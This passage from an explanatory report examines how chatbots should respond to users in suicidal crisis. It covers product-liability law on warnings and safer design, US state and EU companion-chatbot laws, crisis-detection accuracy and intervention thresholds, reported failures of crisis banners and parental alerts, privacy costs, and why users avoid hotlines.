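The higher levels work better because they depend less on what people do. A ventilated hood protects a worker who hasn't read the label or has no gloves. For a chatbot, training the model to refuse requests for suicide methods removes a hazard, involving another person guards against the danger that remains, and showing a hotline number is a warning. But while solvent fumes have no benefit, a late-night conversation with a chatbot may be a distressed user's only company as well as a risk to them, so ending it is not necessarily the safest choice.

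### Warnings and safer designs in product law

American product law once allowed an adequate warning to excuse an unsafe design. The authority for this was comment j of the Second Restatement of Torts, a summary of court-made law that judges often follow but do not have to. Under comment j, a seller could assume that people would read and obey a warning, and a product that was safe for those who obeyed was not defective.

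The Third Restatement, published in 1998, takes the opposite position. *Remove Child Before Washing*, an article on product warnings, quotes comment l to section 2, under which a warning is not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design". A company must design a risk out of a product if it can reasonably do so and a warning would leave a significant part of that risk in place. If no safer design is reasonable, an adequate warning is normally enough.

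FindLaw's *New Warnings About Product Liability* describes a Texas case in which a man saw a prominent warning against putting a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim, with a picture of an exploding tyre throwing someone into the air. He mounted the tyre anyway, and it exploded, causing permanent brain damage. His lawyer argued that other manufacturers already used a safer design, and the Texas Supreme Court upheld the verdict in his favour. Under the old rule, the warning would probably have protected the manufacturer.

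As *Restatement Third, Torts* explains, the newer rule also requires the injured person in most design cases to show that a reasonable alternative design was available when the company sold the product, and courts weigh the product's risks against its usefulness. A family suing over a chatbot could point to later improvements, such as OpenAI's October 2025 update, but would have to show that the company could have made them earlier.

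OpenAI has argued that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT. The magazine *In Compliance*, which covers product regulation, describes failure to follow warnings as a kind of foreseeable misuse that designers should plan for. A company that knows some users will ignore a hotline message would struggle to argue that this was unforeseeable. Still, California's courts have their own tests for defective design and have yet to decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

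### Six questions

The evidence on warnings and the principle in comment l suggest six questions for deciding whether a message is enough.

- **Is missing knowledge the cause of the risk?** A message can supply a fact, but it does little for someone who already knows it.
- **Will the user notice the message?** A standing line that looks the same every day soon fades from attention.
- **Can this user act on it at that moment?** Someone who could follow the advice at noon may be too drunk, frightened or hopeless at midnight.
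- **Is the action easy?** Opening a link is easy, while explaining suicidal thoughts to a stranger is not.
- **Is failure reversible?** A wrong date in a draft can be corrected later, but a death cannot.
- **Is a safer design impractical?** If a company could reasonably remove a serious risk itself, it should not leave that job to the user.

A message is inadequate as the only safeguard if the user already knows the information in it, does not see it, cannot act on it or finds the action too hard. How much failure is tolerable depends on how reversible the harm is. Suppose nine in ten people follow a warning, which would be an excellent result. Out of 1,000 people, 100 would still not follow it. If the warning is about a faulty recipe, those 100 people cook a bad dinner, but if they are in suicidal crisis, they go without help.

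A warning that works fairly well is still inadequate if a practical redesign would remove a serious danger that the warning leaves behind. The company need not redesign its product to prevent minor harms, such as a few bad meals. A warning that fails remains inadequate even when no safer design exists, so the company has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk or withdraw the feature.

No court or regulator uses this test, and many of the answers are matters of degree. It is mainly useful for showing which part of a safeguard is missing.

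### The test applied to three users

| Question | Calm adult checking a fact | Lonely adult using a companion app | Person disclosing suicidal intent at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is missing knowledge the cause? | Often | Rarely | Rarely |
| Will they notice the message? | Yes, if it appears beside a doubtful claim | At first | Probably |
| Can they act on it now? | Yes | Usually | Often not |
| Is the action easy? | Usually | No | No |
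| Is failure reversible? | Usually | Often, but slowly | No |
| Is a safer design impractical? | Partly | No | No |
| **Is a warning enough?** | **Yes** | **No** | **No** |

Suppose a calm adult asks a chatbot when a bridge opened. A caution beside the date, with a link to a source, is adequate because the adult may not realise that the chatbot is unreliable on dates, no company can yet remove every error, and checking takes a minute. Whether a caution is enough depends on the task as much as on the person. If the same adult asks how much medicine to give a baby, a mistake could be irreversible, so the chatbot needs to do more than add a caution.

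A reminder that the AI is not human tells the lonely adult nothing new. They can easily close the app, but finding companionship elsewhere is much harder. The company, however, could make simple changes, such as removing messages that make users feel guilty for saying goodbye and letting users set their own limits. The test shows that the company cannot treat the reminder as its safeguard, but it does not justify locking this person out.

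A chatbot's response to someone who discloses suicidal intent needs to include a crisis hotline number, but the referral is not an adequate safeguard on its own. The person may not know the number, the message is easy to include, and some people will use it. But hopelessness may keep others from calling, and the company can also withhold dangerous information and make it easier for them to reach another person.

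### What current laws require

Twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). All twelve require companies to disclose that the chatbot is an AI, detect expressions of suicidal thoughts and refer users to help. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii already apply, and the other nine start in 2027. The table covers some of the main US laws and two provisions of the European Union's AI Act, with their status on 5 December 2026.

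| Law | Main messages required | Main conduct required | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | Not-human notices; crisis referral | Reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal statements | In force since 5 November 2025 |
| California, SB 243 | Not-human notice if users would otherwise be misled; crisis referral; break reminders for known minors | Protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content; measures against sexual content for known minors | In force since 1 January 2026 |
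| California, SB 1119 | AI notices, usage reminders and crisis referral for children | Time limits, parental controls, curbs on harmful replies, and extra steps in an emergency, all for children | Passed; these duties start on 1 July 2027 |
| New York, Article 48 | – | Ban on twelve kinds of unsafe feature for under-18s; age checks | Passed; starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | AI disclosure; crisis referral | Further intervention if suicidal statements continue | Passed; starts on 1 January 2027 |
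| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Notice that the user is dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious | – | Start date of 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | – | Ban on harmful exploitation of certain vulnerabilities | Applies since 2 February 2025 |

New York's first law mostly requires companies to show users messages. *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (AGORA, 2025) requires a notice at the start of an interaction, which need not appear more than once a day, and another at least every three hours if the conversation continues. The notice must state that the user is not communicating with a human, but need not mention emotions. Companies must also make reasonable efforts to "address" suicidal statements, but the only response the law specifies is a referral. The state attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, as Mitrani notes in *New York’s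 AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

The law defines a companion narrowly. The system must remember past sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotions and sustain a personal dialogue, and the law exempts products designed and marketed mainly for research, technical help or efficiency. A general assistant that someone starts using for homework and later confides in may not be covered. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies are trying to word state bills to exempt some of their key products.

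California's SB 243 is broader, covering systems "capable of meeting a user's social needs". *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) also requires a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing suicide and self-harm content. This rule governs conduct and applies to adults as well as children. For adults, California requires a not-human notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human. This notice fits the test better than a timed reminder because it goes to people who may not know they are talking to a machine. The EU's Article 50(1) has a similar exception for cases where it is obvious that the person is dealing with an AI.

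Elsewhere, laws often require the reminder for all users. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists five states that require it every three hours for everyone: Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York and Rhode Island. Connecticut and Washington require it every three hours for adults and every hour for minors. The experiments described earlier give little reason to expect the reminder to help adults much if they already know they are talking to a chatbot.

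Newer laws go further on conduct, mainly for children. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 1119, also known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a child will by default be able to chat for one hour at a time and two hours a day, without push notifications or lasting memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent will be able to change these settings. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm, discouraging breaks or expressing romantic interest. They must also test, with children and parents, whether people can find and use the safety features, a requirement that addresses whether anyone notices a safeguard more directly than most other provisions do.

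When a child's threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, the statute's emergency provision lets the company choose between notifying a linked parent and giving the child a direct way to connect to a crisis line. A call button makes it easier to get help, but the child still has to press it. The company must try to notify a parent only later, if it learns that the child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. This is weaker than some accounts suggest. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that a company will have to alert parents if its chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, a press release from the legislators who wrote the bill, gives a similar description.

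SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, including the three-hour break reminder and the measures against sexual content. Most California laws take effect on 1 January after they pass, and the deletion has no delayed start date, but the replacement duties don't start until July. Children in California may therefore have less statutory protection in the first half of 2027 than they have now. Losing the break reminders would probably matter less than losing the measures against sexual content.

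New York's second law, signed on 28 October 2026, is almost entirely about conduct. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that a court could order a company that breaks the law to pay damages, shut down the chatbot and destroy data. In *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, LaCasse lists pretending to be human and encouraging self-harm among the banned features. The law firm Fox Rothschild notes that any contract term waiving liability for a violation is void.

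Most states require little more than a referral for a suicidal adult. Tobey and colleagues identify Colorado, Georgia and Oregon as the exceptions, because their laws require a further response to repeated or severe signs of crisis. Oregon requires companies to use clinical best practice to decide how to respond when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. Individuals will be able to sue in Oregon for $1,000 per violation, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

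Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act regulates conduct, but it covers few cases in which users cannot act on warnings. It bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if this materially distorts their behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. The company need not have intended the distortion. The ban might cover a companion app that exploited an elderly user's isolation to keep them paying. It probably would not cover a chatbot that gave a suicidal user only a phone number, since failing to help someone is different from exploiting them. A brief crisis in an otherwise healthy adult also does not clearly fit any of the listed vulnerabilities.

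Disclaimers can weaken a law. Several states ban AI systems from providing therapy or posing as therapists. In MedCity News' *Faceless Advice, Real Consequences*, the psychiatrist John Torous argues that such bans are impossible to enforce because nearly every chatbot's terms describe it as a wellness tool, not therapy. SB 1119 may avoid this problem for children because it restricts attempts to diagnose or treat a child, however the product's terms describe it.

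### The objection from paternalism

Restrictions designed for people in crisis also limit people who are not in crisis. In *Danger Is My Business*, Ausness (2014) includes personal autonomy and consumer choice among the interests that may sometimes outweigh product safety. On this view, people have a right to do risky things and to buy dangerous products, including ones that are cheaper because they are less safe.

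The objection is stronger for chatbots than for tyres, because restricting a chatbot can limit what people can talk about. A novelist may need to write about suicide, and a bereaved father may want to discuss his daughter's. Someone who has had suicidal thoughts for years may value a place to mention them without causing alarm. If certain words end the conversation or alert a relative, people will learn to avoid them, and the company will lose the signs it was looking for. The law also presumes that adults can make their own decisions, and a company cannot assess a user's capacity from a few lines of text.

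Under SB 1119, a company that does not want to determine users' ages may instead apply most of the children's protections to everyone. An adult would then face the one-hour and two-hour limits until the company actually knew that they were not a child.

The objection does not apply to some behavioural safeguards. Removing an AI companion's guilt-inducing goodbyes, for example, restricts the company and leaves the user free to stay as long as they like. For measures that do restrict users, the best reply is that a company can make them graded and temporary, and let people choose them in advance.

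Graded safeguards match the response to the danger. A vague remark about feeling low might lead only to a question and a more supportive reply, while a stated suicide plan for tonight could justify withholding some information and urging the person more strongly to contact someone. Severe suicidal states often pass within hours, so a temporary restriction lasting one evening might be enough. Safeguards chosen in advance respect autonomy most directly. A person who is well could name a friend for the company to contact, or set a nightly limit that they cannot remove on impulse.

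This reply answers much of the objection but not all of it. Grading depends on judging risk correctly, and the people who most need a safeguard may never choose one. Advance choices also raise the question of whether a user's earlier or later wishes count if they change their mind in a crisis. A chatbot can restore a restricted feature the next morning, but telling a mother that her adult son wrote about suicide cannot be undone. Involving another person without the user's consent therefore requires a more serious and immediate danger than a short restriction does. Under a related limit in SB 1119, a company should not notify a child's parent if doing so would risk serious harm to the child.

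### The case for a duty of care

Detailed rules cover only the dangers that legislators have thought of. A statutory duty of care would require companies to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, whatever form it took. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) argues that Congress should impose such a duty to protect minors and should require companies to test for risks and publish the results. The group points out that no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children, and that companies can abandon voluntary commitments.

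A duty of this kind would have two advantages over lawsuits like the Raines'. It could apply whether a chatbot was a product or a service, and it could require precautions before anyone died. Precautions matter because compensation may come too late or not at all. Character.AI, a companion chatbot company facing claims over several teenagers' suicides, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

One of the group's examples is less convincing. In October, the nonprofit Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk", partly because it did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or professional. Americans for Responsible Innovation believes a duty of care would probably have led OpenAI to find and fix this before release. It might have, but a specific rule on crisis referrals addresses the same failure, so the example supports better enforcement at least as much as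 a broader duty.

Earlier versions of California's SB 1119 would have imposed a general duty on companies to ensure that a chatbot posed no "unreasonable risk" of certain harms to minors, according to successive summaries published by CalMatters (2026). The final law instead requires companies to assess the risks to children and reasonably mitigate the ones they identify, which is narrower because it depends on each company's own assessment. Prosecutors can enforce this duty, but families can sue only over some of the more specific rules, such as those on crisis protocols and default settings.

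A fair objection to a general duty is that "unreasonable risk" is vague. A company might not know whether it had complied until a court ruled, and might restrict useful conversations to be safe. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, prefers transparency, parental controls and targeted safeguards against documented harms, and warns that nearly 100 state bills could produce a confusing patchwork of rules. Detailed rules also draw objections. Trade associations called SB 1119 overly prescriptive, and another group feared disproportionate costs for startups, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

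Existing law may also do more than supporters of a new duty suggest. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under their consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. However, those cases concern alleged past harm, and the states have yet to win them.

The best arrangement is probably a general duty with a minimum set of specific rules and official guidance on what counts as reasonable. Colorado is trying something similar on a smaller scale. Its law requires "reasonable measures" against certain replies to minors, and its attorney general has proposed rules listing the factors the office would consider, including how effective the available safeguards are and how well a company tests and monitors its own safeguards. A company that relied on a reminder would then need evidence that the reminder worked.

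Congress may move in a different direction. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft bill that would create a duty of care aimed at catastrophic risks, such as biological or nuclear threats, and override state AI laws. Negotiators had not published a text by mid-September, so it was unclear whether the override would cover state rules on companion chatbots. If it did, the bill could leave suicidal users with less legal protection than they have now.

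## Detecting a crisis and deciding when to intervene

Before a company can respond differently to users in crisis, it has to identify them. Because crises are rare, many of its alerts will be false. A false alarm does little harm if the chatbot only asks a question, but a great deal if police are sent to the user's home. The company therefore needs to be more certain that a crisis is real when its planned response would do more harm if the alert were false.

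### From a message to a response

Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to transfer his dog's microchip registration to a new owner. The question is ordinary on its own, but an hour earlier he mentioned that he had lost his job and stopped sleeping, and the week before, in a separate chat, he wrote that his sister would be better off without him. A system that reads only the latest message will miss the signs that he may be giving away his dog because he is considering suicide.

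Detection starts with signals from a single message, a whole conversation or an account's history. A classifier, usually a small AI model that sorts text into categories, turns these signals into a score. The company sets a threshold, and a score above it triggers a response. A lower threshold catches more people in crisis but also flags more people who are not.

The chatbot can also judge the risk itself. It can consider context and ask a follow-up question, but its judgement may become less reliable in a long conversation. A separate classifier keeps working even when a user has drawn the chatbot into a role-play, though it applies a narrower test. OpenAI and Anthropic use both methods.

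### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists among the tools that scan ChatGPT for dangerous activity. Trained staff then read flagged conversations in context. OpenAI also told NPR that it trains ChatGPT to recognise indirect cues (*ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis*, 2026).

OpenAI uses the safety summaries mentioned earlier to connect remarks from separate chats. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) says that a specially trained model writes short factual notes about earlier signs of risk. The company keeps the notes for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In internal tests on suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations and by 39% across several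 conversations. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% of cases or from 60% to 90%. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some probably contain errors that affect later chats. This work covers self-harm and harm to others, but not psychosis or mania, which can also build up over many conversations.

Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* describes a classifier that scans active conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, and triggers a banner with crisis resources. The classifier flags possible suicidal thoughts, and also fiction about suicide or self-harm. *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that Anthropic would rather offer support to someone who doesn't need it than miss someone who does.

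Claude's banner does not reappear for about two hours after a user sees it. This gap should keep users from getting used to it as quickly. But in the phone surveys described earlier, a stronger desire to die tended to come two to three hours before stronger intent. Someone who dismisses the banner after a vague remark could be in much greater danger before it returns, although Claude can still mention crisis resources in its replies.

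Google's *An update on our mental health work* describes two levels of response in its chatbot, Gemini. A "Help is available" panel appears when a user may need information about mental health. If the conversation suggests a suicide or self-harm crisis, the user instead gets a one-touch connection to a crisis line. Health Tech World's *Google quietly updates Gemini's crisis response as lawsuits mount* (2026) reports that the crisis-line card stays visible for the rest of the conversation, so a user who ignores it at first can still find it later.

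Some protections also depend on a user's age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* describes a system that estimates age from signals such as general topics, the times of day someone uses ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. If the system predicts that a user is under 18, it moves the account to ChatGPT for Teens. When it is unsure, it defaults to the safer version, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*. Anthropic requires users to be adults, reviews accounts whose users say they are younger, and has been developing a classifier for subtler signs of age.

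### Why most alerts can be false

Three measures describe how well a detector works.

- Sensitivity is the share of people in crisis whom the detector flags.
- Specificity is the share of people not in crisis whom it correctly leaves alone.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who really are in crisis.

The third depends on the other two and on prevalence, the share of all users who are in crisis:

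positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The example below uses a prevalence of 0.15%, OpenAI's estimate for explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. The accuracy figures are invented. Both detectors have a sensitivity of 90%.

| Out of 1 million users, 1,500 of them in crisis | 99% specificity | 99.9% specificity |
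|---|---|---|
| People in crisis whom the detector flags | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| People in crisis whom it misses | 150 | 150 |
| Other people whom it flags by mistake | 9,985 | 999 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 12% | 57% |

With 99% specificity, the detector wrongly flags one in every 100 people who are not in crisis, but about seven in eight of its alerts are false. Raising sensitivity to 99% would catch another 135 people, but still only 13% of alerts would be correct. Specificity affects that share much more because very few users are in crisis.

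Human review can remove some false alarms, but it is expensive at this scale. With 900 million weekly users, even the more specific detector would produce about 2.1 million alerts a week, and reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 4,400 full-time staff. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a "small team" of reviewers for that feature, which is presumably enough because users have to opt in and only serious concerns reach the team.

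A detector with many false alarms can still be useful. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* describes a system that a national telehealth provider used to find crisis messages from patients, including messages about domestic violence and thoughts of killing others. On 102,471 messages, it flagged 98% of the crisis messages, and 66% of its alerts were correct. In an earlier test on 481 messages, only 35% of its alerts were correct. After the provider introduced the system, the typical wait before a crisis specialist assessed a message fell from nine hours to between 8 and 13 minutes. The provider could tolerate the false alarms because each one took up only some of a specialist's time. The same system would probably raise a larger share of false alarms on a general chatbot, where crises are likely to be rarer.

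Recognising suicidal thoughts is easier than predicting suicide. Clinicians have long used questionnaires to sort patients into high and low risk, but these scales predict deaths poorly, partly because suicide is rare even among patients. If 100 of 100,000 patients will die by suicide within a year, a scale with a sensitivity and specificity of 80% would rate 20,060 patients as high risk, of whom 80, or about one in 250, would die. The other 20 deaths would be among patients it rated as low risk. A high score is therefore a reason to ask questions and offer help, but a low score does not justify withholding help from someone who wants it.

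### Matching the threshold to the response

A response is worthwhile when its expected benefit to someone in crisis outweighs its expected harm to someone who is not. If *p* is the probability that a user is in crisis, *B* the benefit if they are and *C* the harm if they are not, a company should act when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*. Rearranged, this gives the threshold:

*p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

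If asking a gentle question does 99 times as much good when a person is in crisis as it does harm when they aren't, the threshold is 1%. If sending police to a safe person does as much harm as sending them to someone in danger does good, the threshold is 50%. These values are also invented, and people will disagree about the real ones, but the thresholds for the two responses are likely to be far apart.

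In the example above, an alert from the detector that is right 12% of the time could justify asking the user a question, but not calling the police. Even the detector that is right 57% of the time could not justify calling the police after every alert, because 57% is an average and some of the people it flags are much less likely than that to be in crisis.

A company could therefore use a series of steps, each needing stronger evidence than the last.

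| Evidence | Response | Tolerance for false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| An ambiguous or indirect remark | Ask directly whether the user is thinking about suicide | Very high |
| An explicit statement of suicidal thoughts, or a "yes" to the question | Reply supportively, withhold dangerous information and offer a crisis line | High |
| A stated intention to act soon | Offer an immediate connection to a counsellor and have trained staff review the conversation | Moderate |
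| A serious danger that a reviewer has confirmed | Notify someone the user chose in advance | Low |
| An immediate danger to life that milder steps cannot address | Call emergency services | Very low |

A user can enter at any step, so someone who announces a plan for tonight should not have to answer a screening question before getting help. The chatbot should also withhold dangerous information without waiting for a clear answer, because a mistaken refusal usually does little harm.

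The first step is useful because the answer provides new evidence. Suppose the detector with 99% specificity flags 11,335 people, about 12% of whom are in crisis, and the chatbot asks each of them about suicide. If 70% of those in crisis say yes, and 2% of the others do, 1,145 people will say yes and about 83% of them will be in crisis. But 405 people in crisis will have said no or not answered, so the chatbot should keep checking for signs of crisis after a denial.

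Suicide.ca, an online crisis service in Quebec, uses a similar sequence. According to *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Suicide.ca, Quebec's Digital Suicide Prevention Strategy Platform*, the service asks people at risk whether they plan to attempt suicide in the coming minutes or hours. Anyone who says yes goes straight into the queue with a priority rating. Those who say no or are unsure complete a longer questionnaire about their suicidal thoughts. People who contact a suicide service expect such questions, but chatbot users may be less willing to answer them.

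The National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* reports a panel's proposal for a much lower referral threshold, with chatbots connecting users to crisis services "immediately upon any signal of distress". This would miss fewer people at first. But users who were often referred for everyday complaints would start ignoring referrals sooner, so when distress is vague, the chatbot should probably ask a question first.

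Waiting for better evidence also delays intervention. OpenAI aims to review possible trusted-contact notifications in under an hour, but nearly half the patients in the Innsbruck study had attempted suicide within ten minutes of their first suicidal thought. The automatic steps must therefore work before any reviewer is involved.

### Measured failures

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a feature for medical questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026) tested it within days on fictional patients, including seven with suicidal thoughts. Each case had two versions, one with medical findings such as blood test results and one without. The researchers ran each version 16 times, changing details such as the patient's race and sex, and recorded whether a banner linking to the 988 crisis line appeared.

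Four of the 14 versions triggered the banner, and the other ten never did in 160 attempts. One patient was a 27-year-old who had had suicidal thoughts for weeks and had a method in mind. The banner appeared all 16 times when he described only his symptoms, but never when the message also included normal test results, although the results did not make him any safer. They may have made the message look like a routine medical query.

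The banner's appearance also did not match the severity of the case. Three of the seven patients had active suicidal thoughts and had considered a method, but the banner appeared in only one of the six versions of their cases. It appeared more reliably for a patient who had not considered a method.

This part of the study includes 224 responses but covers only seven patients. In the *Peer Review File*, one reviewer makes a similar criticism of the main experiment, noting that changes to patients' details mostly left the answers unchanged. Another doubts that cases written by clinicians resemble what users type. According to Medical Brief, OpenAI said that the study did not reflect typical use and that the company continually updates the model. A reply without a crisis banner can still be useful. ChatGPT Health advised the 27-year-old to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours whether or not he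 included test results. The study's physicians considered this advice acceptable. Even so, a crisis banner should not disappear because a user includes normal blood test results.

In a later test for Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent. None of these accounts triggered a parental alert. Alerts came only from accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, which suggested to the testers that account history mattered more than the severity of what a teenager wrote. If they are right, the system could miss a teenager who opens an account during a crisis.

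Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings. Two alerts are too few to establish what triggers them, and two in 450 is a detection rate only if every prompt called for an alert. But the lack of alerts from the new accounts is hard to dismiss, because the testers had been explicit. The institute behind the tests gets some of its funding from AI companies, including makers of products it evaluates.

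The same testers found that accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even when a tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. The age-prediction system either did not receive that information or gave it too little weight.

Less obvious risk is even harder to handle. In Common Sense Media's separate assessment of Claude, the chatbot offered crisis resources when users signalled suicidal thoughts, but could not reliably judge when to inform, listen or refer someone elsewhere. Anthropic reports a similar gap in its own tests, where Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages with a clear risk but in only 86% of longer scenarios, which varied in severity.

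### People whom detectors miss or wrongly flag

Detectors learn from examples, so they are likely to do worse on language that is rare in those examples. A teenager may write "unalive" to get around a filter, and a classifier trained mostly on standard English may not recognize a regional expression for despair. A detector that relies on certain words may also miss that expression, and it will flag "this meeting makes me want to die," which is usually a joke.

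Grief is hard even for a person to interpret. A widow who writes that she wants to be with her husband again may be expressing love, suicidal thoughts or both. Asking her is much better than guessing, and a sympathetic listener would naturally ask.

Fiction can trigger false alarms and hide real crises. A novelist working on a chapter about suicide may see crisis banners repeatedly, while another user may attribute their own suicidal thoughts to a character and go undetected. Anthropic's decision to flag fiction is reasonable because the user can dismiss the banner. The same rule would be much harder to defend if each flag led to a call to the user's family.

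Psychosis and mania also need different questions. People in mania often don't think they are ill, so the chatbot would probably get more useful answers by asking about sleep, spending or sudden changes in plans.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not break down their detectors' errors by dialect or culture in these accounts. An overall accuracy figure could therefore hide a much higher error rate for a small group of users.

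### The privacy cost of monitoring

A company has to scan everyone's conversations to find the few people in crisis. Automated scanning is less intrusive than a stranger reading the chat, but an alert can lead to a stranger reading it. A detector with 99% specificity would wrongly flag about 9 million people a week on a chatbot with 900 million weekly users. If staff reviewed every alert, they would read private conversations from all 9 million. OpenAI limits its reviewers' access to user information and binds them to confidentiality, which reduces the risk of a leak but not the number of people whose conversations are read. Asking the user first would reduce that number.

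Detection across conversations also requires the company to keep sensitive information for longer. A safety summary could help ChatGPT interpret the man's question about his dog, but something he wrote in despair last week would then affect how the chatbot responds to him today. OpenAI should tell users how long it keeps these summaries and let them correct mistakes.

Age prediction similarly burdens some adults. If the system wrongly classifies an adult as a minor, they must accept the teen restrictions or verify their age with a live selfie or government ID, depending on the country. According to OpenAI, an outside company, Persona, handles the check and deletes the image or document within seven days. OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate, and stops running age prediction on the account after verification.

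Monitoring can also make detection harder if people hide suicidal thoughts because they fear what an alert will lead to. Anthropic tells users that it does not send their conversations to helplines, and that ignoring the banner has no consequences for their account. People who trust such assurances have less reason to deny having suicidal thoughts when the chatbot asks.

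## From a hotline number to contact with a person

When a chatbot recognises a crisis, it usually gives the user a phone number, but many users never call it. Some have people they could talk to but are afraid of worrying them. Others fear what a professional might do. A company can try to address these fears, and its product can also take over some of the steps of reaching someone, such as placing a call or alerting a friend.

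### What users do after a referral

Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 American adults who had recent mental health problems and had used AI for emotional support. About half had had suicidal thoughts in the past year, and 71.3% were in therapy or taking psychiatric medication. Chatbots had suggested professional or crisis support to 89.1% of the sample, and nearly all of those people thought chatbots should do so.

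Yet the suggestion had no detectable link with contacting a professional afterwards. The odds ratio was 1.09, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 1.86, which is wide enough to include a substantial benefit or a substantial harm. Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were associated with higher odds of contacting a trusted person (odds ratio 2.00, confidence interval 1.34 to 3.49). They were also more strongly linked with contacting a professional than professional referrals were.

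These associations do not show that one kind of suggestion works and the other fails. A woman who often talks to her sister might mention this to a chatbot, which then suggests calling the sister. If she calls, as she would have done anyway, her answers strengthen the association even though the suggestion changed nothing. With hotlines, if chatbots give the number mostly to people in the worst condition, who are least able to call, a useful referral could look ineffective. Respondents were also recalling up to a year of conversations, and for the many already in therapy, "contacting a professional" may have meant going to their next appointment.

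A smaller study had similar results. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) collected written accounts from 53 American adults who had turned to AI during a mental health crisis. Afterwards, 22% used a coping technique that the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer. None reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot had repeatedly told them to. One respondent grew frustrated with these referrals and went to sleep without calling.

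The study defined a crisis broadly, and only four people described active suicidal thoughts. Finding no callers among 53 people also doesn't show that nobody calls. If the true rate were 5%, a sample of that size would contain no callers about 7% of the time.

### Why people avoid crisis services

Varadarajan's respondents most often said they turned to AI instead of a person because they did not want to burden or worry someone (62.4%). Another common reason was fear of being judged or misunderstood (53.0%). Fewer people mentioned cost (30.7%) or the wait for professional help (29.2%). Only 40.1% said they had nobody they trusted, so at least 22% of the sample must have had someone they trusted and still worried about being a burden.

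About a fifth of the respondents (21.3%) were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One was caring for a husband with Alzheimer's disease and had nobody to watch him if the respondent was hospitalized. *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), reports that some people avoid helplines because a call could end in involuntary psychiatric detention. It adds that a police visit can be especially dangerous for minorities at higher risk of police violence. A phone number does not settle these fears, and it does little for the 27.7% of respondents who thought their problem was not serious enough for professional help.

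NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former public health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025 after confiding for months in a ChatGPT "therapist" called Harry. The conversations run to nearly 1,800 pages. Her own therapist did not know that she was suicidal, and her parents and best friend did not know how bad things were. ChatGPT recommended the 988 crisis line, but it is unclear whether she contacted it.

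Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to others. Reiley may be right, but Rottenberg might also have chosen a chatbot because she had already decided to hide her thoughts from the people around her. One case can't show which explanation is right, and neither would fully account for her death. The case does show that a user with a therapist, a close family and a hotline number can be in danger without the people who could help knowing.

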